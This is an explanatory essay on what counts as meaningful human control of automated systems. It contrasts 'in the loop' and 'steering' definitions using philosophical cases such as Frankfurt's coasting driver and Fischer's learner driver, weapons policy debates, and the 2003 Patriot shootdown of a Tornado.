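# Being in the loop and steering as definitions of human control

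## Two answers to the question of what it is to control a machine

A person controls a machine when she makes it do what she wants and can change what it does when she wants something else. After the industrial revolution made machines complicated, engineers developed control theory, a formal account of how any device keeps another in a desired state. The theory doesn't require a person to do the controlling. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room by measuring it and switching the heating on or off. As machines took over more of the measuring, deciding and switching, it became less clear what a person must still do to count as being in control, and lawyers and philosophers began to study the question alongside engineers.

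*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the current debate to weapons that can pick and attack targets by themselves once switched on. From 2013, the British organisation Article 36 argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase means control good enough to prevent unacceptable harm and to leave some person fairly answerable for what a system does. Many governments welcomed it, partly because it let them put off the old dispute about what makes a machine autonomous. It has since spread to cars, medical tools and software that advises on decisions, but people still disagree about what it requires of a person.

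### The two definitions

On the in-the-loop view, a person controls a system if she has a role in the process by which it acts, for instance by approving what it does, watching it or being able to stop it. On the steering view, a person controls a system only if, and to the extent that, she actively directs its behaviour by her own actions. Neither name is an established term, and few authors defend either view in pure form, but parts of both are common in the literature, in statutes and in ordinary talk.

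The in-the-loop view is attractive because an inspector can apply it with a diagram. The inspector checks for a step that waits for a signature, or for a stop button, and does not need to find out what the person at that step knew or thought. This makes the view easy to write into rules, and lawmakers use it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes "the loop" as a general stand-in for a decision-making process and cites an American congressman, Bill Foster, who wanted AI decisions made with "a very strong human in the loop". European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that many readers take those words to demand a human in the decision chain.

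The steering view fits the most familiar example of a person controlling a machine, a driver who directs a car with the wheel and pedals. The view also makes control a matter of degree, since a driver can leave more or less of the work to the car. British law on self-driving vehicles uses the word "control" in much this way. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which was not yet in force when the Act received Royal Assent, defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in a vehicle that is driving itself, is "in position to exercise control" of it, "but is not controlling it". *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official explanatory notes, also treats controlling a vehicle and monitoring it in order to intervene as separate activities. On the in-the-loop view, by contrast, someone who can take over at any moment already has control. A statutory definition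 settles only how to read the statute, but the drafters evidently found it natural to deny that being able to control a car is enough to count as controlling it.

### Enough for control, or required for it

Each view names a feature, and one can make two different claims about a feature. One can claim that it is sufficient for control, so that whoever has it is in control, or that it is necessary, so that nobody is in control without it. That gives four claims:

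- Anyone with a place in the chain controls the system.
- Nobody controls the system without a place in the chain.
- Anyone who actively directs the system controls it.
- Nobody controls the system without actively directing it.

On the in-the-loop view, having a place in the chain is enough for control, while on the steering view, control requires active direction. These views cannot both be true, because a person who only watches has a place in the chain but does not actively direct the system.

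The distinction matters because different cases count against the different claims. Someone who has the feature but lacks control shows that the feature is not sufficient, so the definition is too permissive. Someone who has control without the feature shows that it is not necessary, so the definition is too demanding. A train passenger who can pull the emergency cord has a place in the chain by which the train acts, since she can stop it, but hardly anyone would say that she controls the train. Her case counts against the claim that a place in the chain is sufficient for control, but not against the claim that it is necessary.

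In the debate on weapons, the more contested claim is that control requires a human in the loop. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly deploy weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. His opponents hold that meaningful human control requires a person to take part in the decision, or at least oversee it. Permission and control are different, so someone could accept Wood's conclusion and still say that nobody controls such a weapon while it flies. On roads, the dispute is about whether control requires steering. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* presents a way to keep people in control while minimizing the driver's active role, which makes sense only if control does not require active direction.

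Someone who holds that control requires a human in the loop can defend that view by widening the loop to include planning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report two positions in the weapons debate. Roorda held that NATO's existing targeting procedures, with proper planning and a considered choice of means, preserve meaningful human control. Asaro and others insisted that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. If planning counts as being in the loop, then almost every weapon has someone in the loop, and the requirement excludes very little. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) raise this objection to a Dutch proposal to locate control with the commanders who plan an attack, and regard its "wider loop" as overly permissive. They find that attempts to define human control of weapons are in general either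 too permissive or too restrictive, and they attribute this to applying one formula to all weapons and all uses. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what different formulas would have in common that makes them all formulas for control.

### In, on and off the loop

Writers on automation usually sort systems into three groups by the human's position. A human is in the loop when the system waits for her approval, on the loop when the system acts while she watches and can stop it, and off the loop (or out of it) when the system acts with nobody approving or watching. On the in-the-loop view, despite its name, people in either of the first two positions have control.

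Definitions of being "in the loop" differ. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines a human as in the loop when the system takes no action without her approval. Hobbs and Li think this suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, where a person has time to review the machine's recommendation. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a study of American policy on weapons and cars, defines human-in-the-loop control as "constant and uninterrupted physical control over the system" and gives the example of a person driving a vehicle.

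A flight controller who approves a new course for a spacecraft once a day and otherwise leaves it alone is in the loop by Hobbs and Li's definition. She is not in the loop by Firlej and Taeihagh's, because her involvement is neither constant nor physical. Their definition comes close to the steering view, so a rule requiring "a human in the loop" could mean that a person must approve what the machine does or that a person must operate its controls. Earlier in the same article, however, Firlej and Taeihagh report the usual sense in writing on weapons, in which an in-the-loop machine selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A soldier could give that command and then have no further contact with the weapon.

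Definitions of being on the loop also differ, though less sharply. Firlej and Taeihagh define it by the ability to override the machine, usually as a last resort. Hobbs and Li describe a busier role, in which a person receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts independently.

Baum and Laux propose to replace the spatial words with a causal test. A person is in the loop of a decision-making process if it can never deliver a decision without her contribution, which makes her a gate. She is on the loop if the process delivers decisions by default without her but she can step in to prevent, change or override them, which makes her a switch. An easy way to tell the two apart is to suppose that she falls asleep, since the process stops if she is a gate and carries on if she is a switch. Baum and Laux point out that standard scales of automation hide this difference because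 they list "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" as neighbouring steps.

The causal test can also give different results for different processes in the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The same person is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. She is neither during emergency braking, though she may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. Baum and Laux count setting such limits in advance as another way of being on the loop, provided that she can inspect the results and revise the limits later. So we can't say whether a human is in the loop without specifying the process, which makes the in-the-loop view somewhat harder to check than it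 first appeared.

### Where the loop came from

The loop was originally an engineering concept. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find what may be one of its earliest appearances in a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, who distinguished direct remote operation of a machine from supervisory control. In such a system, a sensor reports the machine's state to a controller, which sends an instruction to an actuator such as a motor. The actuator changes the machine's state, and the sensor reports the new state. The circuit can run without a person, but engineers can also extend it to pass through someone who monitors, operates or reprograms the machine. This person is literally "in the loop" because information from the machine reaches her and her instructions travel back to it.

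Wilson and colleagues object that decision systems have no such circuit. For example (the example is not theirs), software that recommends whether to grant a loan draws on an application form, a credit record and perhaps a bank's past cases, and an employee accepts or rejects its recommendation. Information runs one way, from those sources to the employee, and the outcome does not routinely return to each source as an instruction. Wilson and colleagues allow an exception for systems that keep learning from human feedback. These do have a repeating cycle, but its purpose is to train the machine, not to provide oversight.

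They also think that the metaphor mixes up two kinds of loop. People in a control loop normally act, whereas people in an information loop, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop", are normally told what is happening and do nothing. A company can therefore say it has a human in the loop, and be right in the informational sense, when that person only receives reports. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and point to a legal motive. A proposed European directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to say that a human played a role in theirs.

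Some of this may not damage the in-the-loop view, because the view is stated in terms of a chain, and a chain does not have to close into a circle. Baum and Laux agree that the spatial metaphor "obscures more than it reveals", and they state their test without it. But the metaphor carried an assumption that was true of Sheridan's machines, that an operator inside a control loop sees the effect of each action and can correct it a moment later. An employee who approves loans may never learn which of the applicants she turned away would have repaid. Both have "a place in the chain", but that description leaves out the feedback that made the operator's place worth having.

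### Presence and causal contribution

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that neither being in the loop nor steering is sufficient, at least for the kind of control that matters morally. They say being in the loop is not enough because a person may influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more. She may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful, like an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

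They are more cautious about steering. Someone may make a substantial causal contribution through her own intentional actions, they write, and this "might not be" enough either, because she may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances or may not be in a position to appreciate what the system can really do. For example, a person might deliberately move the controls of an unfamiliar crane with no idea how far the load will swing. It would be odd to say that she has the crane under control, even though it responds to her throughout.

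A defender of the simple definitions could reply that all these people are in control, only badly or weakly, and that "meaningful" control is something further and better. Ordinary speech gives this reply some support, since we can say that a bad driver controls her car. But the reply makes the simple definitions much less useful, because someone who pushes a button by reflex would then satisfy a law that requires "human control", and the law would need the word "meaningful" to require what lawmakers cared about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions for meaningful control from Fischer and Ravizza's notion of guidance control in the philosophy of free will, where an action comes from the agent's own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and tracing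 requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to accept responsibility for it.

### How to test a definition

One way to test a definition of control is to describe a person, a machine and what each can do, in enough detail that most people agree who is in control, and then check whether the definition implies the same answer. The cases may be real or invented, but invented ones let us change a single detail and keep the rest fixed. The method's weakness is that "control" is a loose word. A captain who stands silently on the bridge while the helmsman keeps to the course she ordered is surely in control of the ship, and a defender of the steering view may say that her earlier order was enough to count as steering. When judgements differ like this, arguing further about the word does not help much.

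The other way to define control is to ask what people want it for. Abbink and colleagues find two purposes in the law. Control puts a person in a position to prevent harmful mistakes, and it provides someone whom others can fairly hold to account after harm has happened. A definition fails if it counts people as in control when they can neither prevent harm nor fairly answer for it, even if dictionaries allow that use of the word. A person can also serve one purpose without the other. The passenger with the emergency cord may well prevent an accident, but nobody would hold her answerable for how the train runs.

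Abbink and colleagues warn against defining control solely by its purpose, as whatever makes a person responsible. A court or a company cannot stipulate that someone was in control because it would be convenient to hold someone accountable; she must have been in control by a standard fixed independently of that wish. Purposes can guide the choice of a standard, but the standard must be one that a person can meet or fail to meet. I think this is the strongest reason to keep testing definitions against cases.

 

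### The responsibility gap and four conditions

The second purpose reflects a worry about responsibility gaps, which has driven much of the debate. A responsibility gap occurs when a system does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of armed drones that, once programmed and activated, choose their own targets and kill civilians by mistake. The commander who sent them did not choose those targets and may have had good reason to trust the drones. The programmers wrote the software years earlier and could not foresee the situation. No operator was there to intervene. Each person contributed something, but none seems to have known enough, or been able to do enough, to deserve the blame.

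Appointing somebody to take the blame does not close the gap. Some forms of legal liability require very little control, and a state can make a manufacturer pay for damage that the manufacturer could not have prevented. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it may be unfair to hold a person responsible if she lacks these, and that prosecutors may find it hard to convict her. Responsibility also covers more than blame, and Santoni de Sio's 2024 book *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* devotes a chapter to four different gaps.

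Abbink and colleagues observe that machines often work too fast for a person to intervene responsibly, and that even their designers may be unable to explain how some of them reach a result. A person who meets either simple definition of control, by having a place in the chain or her hands on the controls, can still face both difficulties. Fuller accounts therefore add conditions on the person and her situation, and four of these matter most for the cases that follow. The understanding condition is that she knows enough about the system and the situation to tell when and how to act. The timing condition is that she has enough time to notice, judge and act before the outcome is settled. The capacity condition is that she has the skill, attention and effective means to change the outcome. The motivation condition is that she is willing to use her power for its intended purpose.

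## The coasting driver and the learner with an instructor

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to her, and many answer that it is control. An older answer was that a movement is a person's action if her intention causes it. *Agentially Controlled Action* retells a standard counterexample. A climber, tired of holding the rope on which his friend hangs, forms the intention to let go. His horror at this intention makes him tremble, and he loses his grip. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but he did not control the letting go, and most people would say it happened to him.

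Two other cases from the same field involve cars, so they bear directly on the two simple definitions of control. In one, a driver seems to control a car while doing nothing to it. In the other, a learner steers a car that her instructor could take over at any moment.

### A driver who does nothing

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver likes its speed and direction, so he leaves the wheel and brakes alone all the way down. Frankfurt thought the driver still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene if something goes wrong and could do so fairly effectively.

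This verdict rests on a two-part definition of purposive behaviour. Something must be ready to compensate for whatever would throw the behaviour off course, and it must be independent of whatever makes the compensation necessary. Air resistance grows as the car speeds up and so slows it a little, but it fails the second condition because the excess speed itself produces the correction. A driver who brakes meets that condition, since the slope would speed the car up whether or not he was there.

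The definition doesn't require any adjustment to take place. If nothing pushes the car off course, the driver never has to correct it, and its movement is still purposive. The definition doesn't require a person either. The pupils of the eyes meet it when they adjust to the light, and so does a thermostat. Frankfurt therefore added that a movement is a person's action only if she herself guides it.

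We can see what the driver contributes by removing parts of his contribution while the car keeps to the same path. Suppose he falls asleep at the top of the hill. The car reaches the bottom just as before, but nobody would have braked if a child had run into the road. If he is awake but the steering wheel is locked, he has lost control of the car's direction but can still slow it by braking. If he doesn't know about the lock, he will mistakenly feel as much in control as before. If the wheel and brakes work but mud covers the windscreen, he can make any correction but can't tell which one the car needs, or when.

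From outside, the car would look the same in all four descents. Frankfurt's driver must therefore be in control because of what he could and would have done if the descent had gone differently.

On the steering view, the coasting driver isn't in control, since he directs nothing, so the view is too demanding. One could reply, as with the captain on the bridge, that he steered earlier, when he pointed the car down the hill and let off the brake. But the driver who fell asleep had also pointed his car down the hill, so if earlier steering were enough, he would be in control while he slept.

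The steering view also has a problem with degrees of control. *Agentially Controlled Action* points out that we can suppose any touch of the wheel or pedals would have made Frankfurt's driver less likely to arrive. A nervous driver who keeps making needless corrections directs the car more than Frankfurt's driver does, so on the steering view he has more control, even though he is less likely to arrive.

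The in-the-loop view correctly implies that Frankfurt's driver, who watches the car and can stop it, is in control. But it wrongly implies the same about the driver behind the muddy windscreen, because he can also stop the car. A diagram of the system would show even the sleeping driver in the loop, since his seat, wheel and pedals are all where they should be.

Wheeler argues in *Autonomy*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that being in control of something doesn't require controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer has no power over the wind, but she can allow for it, or even exploit it, to score from a free kick. The same reasoning applies to the coasting driver, whom some people may still hesitate to call the controller because gravity moves the car.

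### The learner and the second set of controls

The second case, the learner with an instructor, comes from the philosopher John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997). Fischer begins with an ordinary drive in which he wants to turn right, so he turns the wheel and guides the car to the right. He could have steered it left instead. He then supposes that the steering has a hidden fault, so that if he tried to turn any other way, the car would veer right exactly as it does now. Since he only tries to turn right, the fault makes no difference. In a footnote, Fischer gets the same effect with a driving-school car. The learner turns right, but the instructor has his own set of controls and would have forced the car to the right if the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere.

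Fischer uses these cases to separate two kinds of control. A person has guidance control when she guides the car in a certain way, and regulative control when she has the power to guide it differently. In the ordinary drive, the driver has both. The learner has only guidance control, because she turns the car in the normal way but could not have made it go anywhere else. In Fischer's words, she controls the car but does not have "control over" it.

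Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on this distinction, most fully in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. If the learner turns right in order to splash a pedestrian, she can't excuse herself by pointing out that the instructor would have forced the same turn, since he played no part in what she did. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer compares this with John Locke's example of a man who decides, for his own reasons, to stay in a room he doesn't know is locked. The man stays voluntarily, although he could not have left.

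These people arguably did have alternatives, since the man could have tried the door and the learner could have tried to turn left. Frankfurt had already removed even those in a 1969 paper, by imagining someone who monitors a person's brain and steps in at the first inclination to choose otherwise. That inclination may still be a flicker of an alternative, but Fischer thinks it is too slight to be what makes a person responsible.

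Frankfurt's two ideas are hard to reconcile, and Ezio Di Nucci argues that they are incompatible. Frankfurt's coasting driver, for example, is in control because he could correct the car's course. The learner can't correct hers, because the instructor would override her as soon as she tried. She therefore seems to have no control over where the car goes by that test, but on Fischer's account she has guidance control, which is all the control that responsibility requires.

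### Reasons and ownership

An action is under a person's guidance control if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. The mechanism is just the way the action comes about, which for the learner is her ordinary practical thinking. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and ask whether the same kind of thinking would have led her to turn the wheel the other way if she had seen a barrier across the road on the right. The instructor's ability to override her doesn't affect the result, because an override would be a different mechanism.

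Fischer distinguishes three strengths of responsiveness:

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation, with the same laws of nature, in which she has reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- It is moderately responsive if, in addition, she recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.

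A driver who knows that she ought to slow down, and doesn't bother, is still controlling her car, so control can't require strong responsiveness. Weak responsiveness isn't enough, since a learner who would turn away from a road to avoid a puddle, but could see no reason to turn away from a crowd, would have it. Fischer therefore requires moderate responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them.

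Some people recognise a reason but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees that she should go into the street to help someone, but whose phobia makes this extremely hard. Under the theory, she has an excuse, as do people affected by potent drugs that they took through no fault of their own.

Ownership is a separate condition because a person could respond well to reasons through a mechanism that someone else secretly installed, for instance by hypnosis or brain stimulation. To make a mechanism her own, she must take responsibility for it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who extend the theory to machines, this requires her to believe, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for those effects. If she knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she has adopted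 the coin toss as her way of deciding and can't blame it for the result.

These conditions cover the movements of the learner's hands. The car's turn is a further consequence, so Fischer adds a condition on the link between the two. Let B be the way she actually moves, and C the consequence, here the car's turning right. She has guidance control of C if her mechanism is her own and there is some other movement, B*, such as turning the wheel left, for which both of these hold:

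1. In some possible situation the same kind of mechanism operates, she has reason to do B*, and she does it.
2. If she did B*, the same kind of process linked her hands to the car, and nothing started a new chain of causes leading to C, then C would not happen.

If the instructor seized his wheel, he would start a new chain of causes, but he never does. We therefore leave out that intervention and ask what the car would have done if the learner had turned left while he sat still. It would have gone left, so she has guidance control of the turn.

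Fischer's reason for this comes from cases where people do nothing, two of which he borrows from Alison McIntyre. In both, a forest ranger believes that she could stop a fire by lighting a second fire in its path, and decides not to. In the first version, her fuel tank is empty and her matches are wet, so trying would have achieved nothing, and she doesn't seem responsible for failing to stop the fire. In the other, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have changed her mind if she had seriously considered acting. She still couldn't have stopped the fire, but she does seem responsible. The difference is that in this version the fire's spread depends on her not lighting the second fire.

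Fischer's treatment of omissions also fits the coasting driver. A person has guidance control of an omission if it results from her own responsive mechanism and the outcome depends on it. Frankfurt's driver leaves the wheel alone because he sees no need to touch it, and if he had turned it, the car would have turned. The driver with the locked wheel, like the ranger with the wet matches, lacks this control. He is content with the car's direction, but turning the wheel would not have changed it.

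### What the instructor controls

Fischer puts the instructor in the car to take away the learner's alternatives, but the same questions apply to the instructor. An ordinary instructor would step in only to prevent an accident. If the learner drives well, the instructor never steps in, so on the steering view he never controls the car. Yet he watches the road, and he has his own brake and knows how to use it. He is in much the same position as Frankfurt's driver, except that a learner, rather than a slope, moves the car. If Frankfurt's driver guides his car, the instructor seems to guide his too.

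The account of omissions gives the same result, because the instructor leaves the car alone for a good reason and the car would have slowed if he had braked. His role also meets the two purposes of control, since he can prevent harm and people would rightly hold him to account if he watched the learner drive into a cyclist without braking.

Unlike a slope, a learner has intentions of her own, which make her harder to predict but also give the instructor another way to direct the car. Wheeler reports Dennett's observation that one can sometimes control something that controls itself, by controlling the outside factors it responds to. An instructor who says "take the next right" is doing something like this.

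So the learner and the instructor can both be in control of the car at once, in different ways. The learner does most of the guiding from moment to moment, but the instructor has power over where the car goes, and she can't make it do anything he would prevent. The user-in-charge in British law is in a position rather like the instructor's.

On the in-the-loop view both of them control the car, which seems right. But an instructor who spends the lesson answering messages has the same place in the chain as one who watches the road, and so does one whose brake pedal has come loose from its cable. On this view all three instructors control the car, although the differences between them matter for the learner's safety.

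### Success that can be repeated

People can also have more or less control. According to Joshua Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021), a person has control roughly to the extent that she can repeatedly carry out an intention across a suitable range of circumstances. A novice who throws one dart and hits the bullseye has done what she intended, but if she would miss with the next nine, she had little control over where the dart went.

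For drivers, the relevant circumstances include the things that could go wrong on the way. Suppose two drivers coast down the same hill, each intending to stop safely at the bottom. Nothing goes wrong, neither touches the wheel or the brakes until the end, and both stop at the same spot. The first has a good car and a clear view. The second has worn brakes and can see only a few metres of road through his misted windscreen. The table lists twenty disturbances that might have occurred and how many each driver could have corrected. All the numbers are invented.

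| Disturbance | Number | First driver corrects | Second driver corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drifts towards the verge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The car gains too much speed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| An obstacle appears ahead | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The road is slippery | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 6 |

If we count every disturbance equally, the first driver would have succeeded in 18 of the 20 disturbed descents (90%) and the second in 6 of 20 (30%). Their actual descents were identical, so we can't see this difference in their steering or its result.

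A long record of descents may not reveal it clearly either. Suppose nothing goes wrong on nine descents out of ten, and one of the twenty disturbances, chosen at random, occurs on the tenth. The first driver's overall success rate is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, and the second driver's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93%. In a hundred descents, the first would fail about once and the second about seven times, but someone who looked only at the success rates might think the two drivers nearly equal.

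The example also shows a weakness in Shepherd's account, which is how to choose the suitable range of circumstances. If we count only drifting towards the verge, the two drivers have equal control. If we add twenty disasters that no driver could correct, such as a landslide across the whole road, the first driver's score falls to 18/40 = 45%, although nothing about him or his car has changed. The right choice depends partly on why we are asking. Someone who wants to prevent harm should include disturbances likely to cause harm on that hill, and should probably give an obstacle ahead more weight than a slight drift.

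Success must also come about through the person's own efforts. If an instructor is determined that the car will turn right, the learner's right turns are extremely reliable, because he turns the wheel for her whenever her hands slip. The car then goes where she intended, but those turns shouldn't count as her successes, so Fischer's attention to the actual mechanism is a useful supplement to counting successes.

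### Whether unexercised control is only potential

The examples of Frankfurt's driver and the instructor suggest that control is a capacity that a person can have without constantly exercising it. One might object that an unexercised capacity is only potential control. A front-seat passenger could seize the steering wheel, but nobody thinks she controls the car while she looks out of the window.

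*Agentially Controlled Action* develops this objection against Frankfurt and several later philosophers, who hold that the ability to intervene is sufficient for control. Its main example is breathing. The brainstem usually regulates a person's breathing, using information about the oxygen and carbon dioxide in her blood, but she can take over at will, and does when she is short of breath. If being ready to intervene were enough, every ordinary breath would be something she does, perhaps even while asleep, since breathing trouble can wake her. Some defenders of the capacity view reply that this ability is too limited to count, because nobody can hold her breath indefinitely. But a sufficiently determined person might control her posture deliberately for as long as she liked, and the unthinking adjustments that normally keep her upright still don't seem to be her actions.

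The paper then explains the coasting driver's control differently. She keeps watching the car's speed and direction and deciding that they need no correction. If she closed her eyes or let her mind wander, she would no longer be in control. On this explanation, her attention is itself a small exercise of control, and she is in control because of what she is actually doing.

She must pay attention, but this doesn't show that control is something other than a capacity. When she closes her eyes, she can't tell when to brake, so she also loses the capacity to correct the car. Someone who thinks control is a capacity would therefore expect her to lose control at that moment. Her need to pay attention doesn't help the steering view either, since watching a car doesn't change where it goes.

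Breathing is the harder example, and the best reply is probably that it raises a different question. To ask whether a breath is a person's action is to ask whether she or her brainstem produced it. With a car, we usually know already that an engine or a slope is moving it, so when we ask whether someone controls it, we want to know whether she can make it do something else when there is reason to. A person can have that sort of control over her breathing even if most of her breaths are not her actions.

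The front-seat passenger has a little of this capacity. She isn't watching for trouble, she has no brake, and she would have to reach across another person to do anything. She might correct two or three of the twenty disturbances on the hill. The sleeping driver may be highly skilled, but he would have to wake up and work out where he was before he could brake, whereas Frankfurt's driver can brake without doing either. "Potential control" is a fair description of what the sleeping driver has.

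Some cases fall in between, and how we should judge them depends on how fast things are happening. Suppose a driver who glances down at a map needs two seconds to look up and brake. At walking pace, the car travels about three metres in that time, and on an empty road she is still in control of it. At fifty miles an hour it travels about 45 metres, so she is not in control of it if there is a junction 30 metres ahead.

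## Weapon operators who fire on a signal, and weapons that act after launch

A soldier alone in a room might have orders to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon outside, but she doesn't know what switches the bulb on, where the weapon points or who is near it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe an operator like this, credit the example to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and conclude that a human has fired the weapon but her control over it is far from meaningful. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats, uses a similar operator as evidence that a person can be in the loop without meaningful control.

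### The light and the button

The weapon can't fire while the operator is asleep, so she is what Baum and Laux call a gate, and no one could have a firmer place in the chain. If a place in the chain were enough for control, she would control the weapon's attacks.

Suppose the bulb lights up a hundred times, ninety times for an enemy aircraft and ten times for a friendly one. If she presses the button every time, the weapon fires at all ten friendly aircraft, just as it would if an engineer had wired the bulb straight to the trigger. She could refuse to press, but she can't tell when she should. If she refuses half the time at random, the weapon will fire on average at 45 enemy aircraft and five friendly ones, so one shot in ten is still a mistake. If she has a screen on which she can recognise eight of the ten friendly aircraft, and she holds her fire only for those, the weapon fires 92 times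 and two of those shots are mistakes. The improvement comes entirely from what she knows, since the button is the same.

An operator who presses a button on a signal does control whether the weapon fires, as a defender of the in-the-loop view might point out, so we need to ask what human control should be over. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three possibilities: the weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), and individual attacks. The button operator has some control over the weapon because she can stop it from firing, but she has none over whom it attacks, which is what the laws of war are mostly about.

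The example doesn't specify whether someone other than the operator is in control. If an officer in the next room can see the targets and switches on the bulb only after checking each one, he controls the attacks and she merely carries out his orders. The example is troubling only if nobody in the chain of command knows more than she does.

### What the example led people to require

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, and Wood credits the wording to Richard Moyes of that organisation. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the paper set three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for treating any object as a target. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the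 people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The button operator clearly meets only the second requirement.

Article 36 (2016) later explained that the word "meaningful" mainly serves to mark a definition that states still have to work out. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" would have raised the same question. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and someone who presses a fire button on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't have control in any substantive sense. From these they derive four elements:

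- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she seeks, how the technology works and the context in which she uses it.
- A person acts while the information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes include accountability on this list partly because people who expect to answer for their actions will take more care. It bears on the motivation condition more than on the others, because the prospect of a court martial doesn't give anyone more power over a missile.

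Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, started instead from how soldiers control the weapons they already have. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find the target, and a computer then guides the missile. They still think she is in control, because she combines the sensor readings with what she knows about her weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation. Unlike the button operator, who also gets a signal from a machine, she makes a judgement.

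They conclude that meaningful control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. No one has to know everything. A pilot, for example, can rely on others to have checked a planned target, but each person is responsible for their own part.

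In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back. By the committee's standard, no archer ever had meaningful control of an arrow, so it is too demanding. Their own requirement of "enough" information avoids this problem but leaves unclear how much a person needs when a machine supplies nearly all of it and she has to act quickly.

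### A Patriot battery in Kuwait

An American missile crew faced that problem in the first days of the Iraq war. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a missile from a US Army Patriot battery destroyed it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force inquiry.

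The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

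The Patriot operators had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general rather than the particular ones they faced from Iraq, and it did not focus on spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them.

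The Patriot crew knew far more than the button operator. They understood what their weapon was for and what the symbol meant, and they could have held their fire. But they had little means of checking whether the symbol was wrong. The computer had already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew relied on the same missing reply, they were mostly repeating the computer's test, so they couldn't catch an error that the missing reply had helped to cause. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power loss that set off no cockpit warning.

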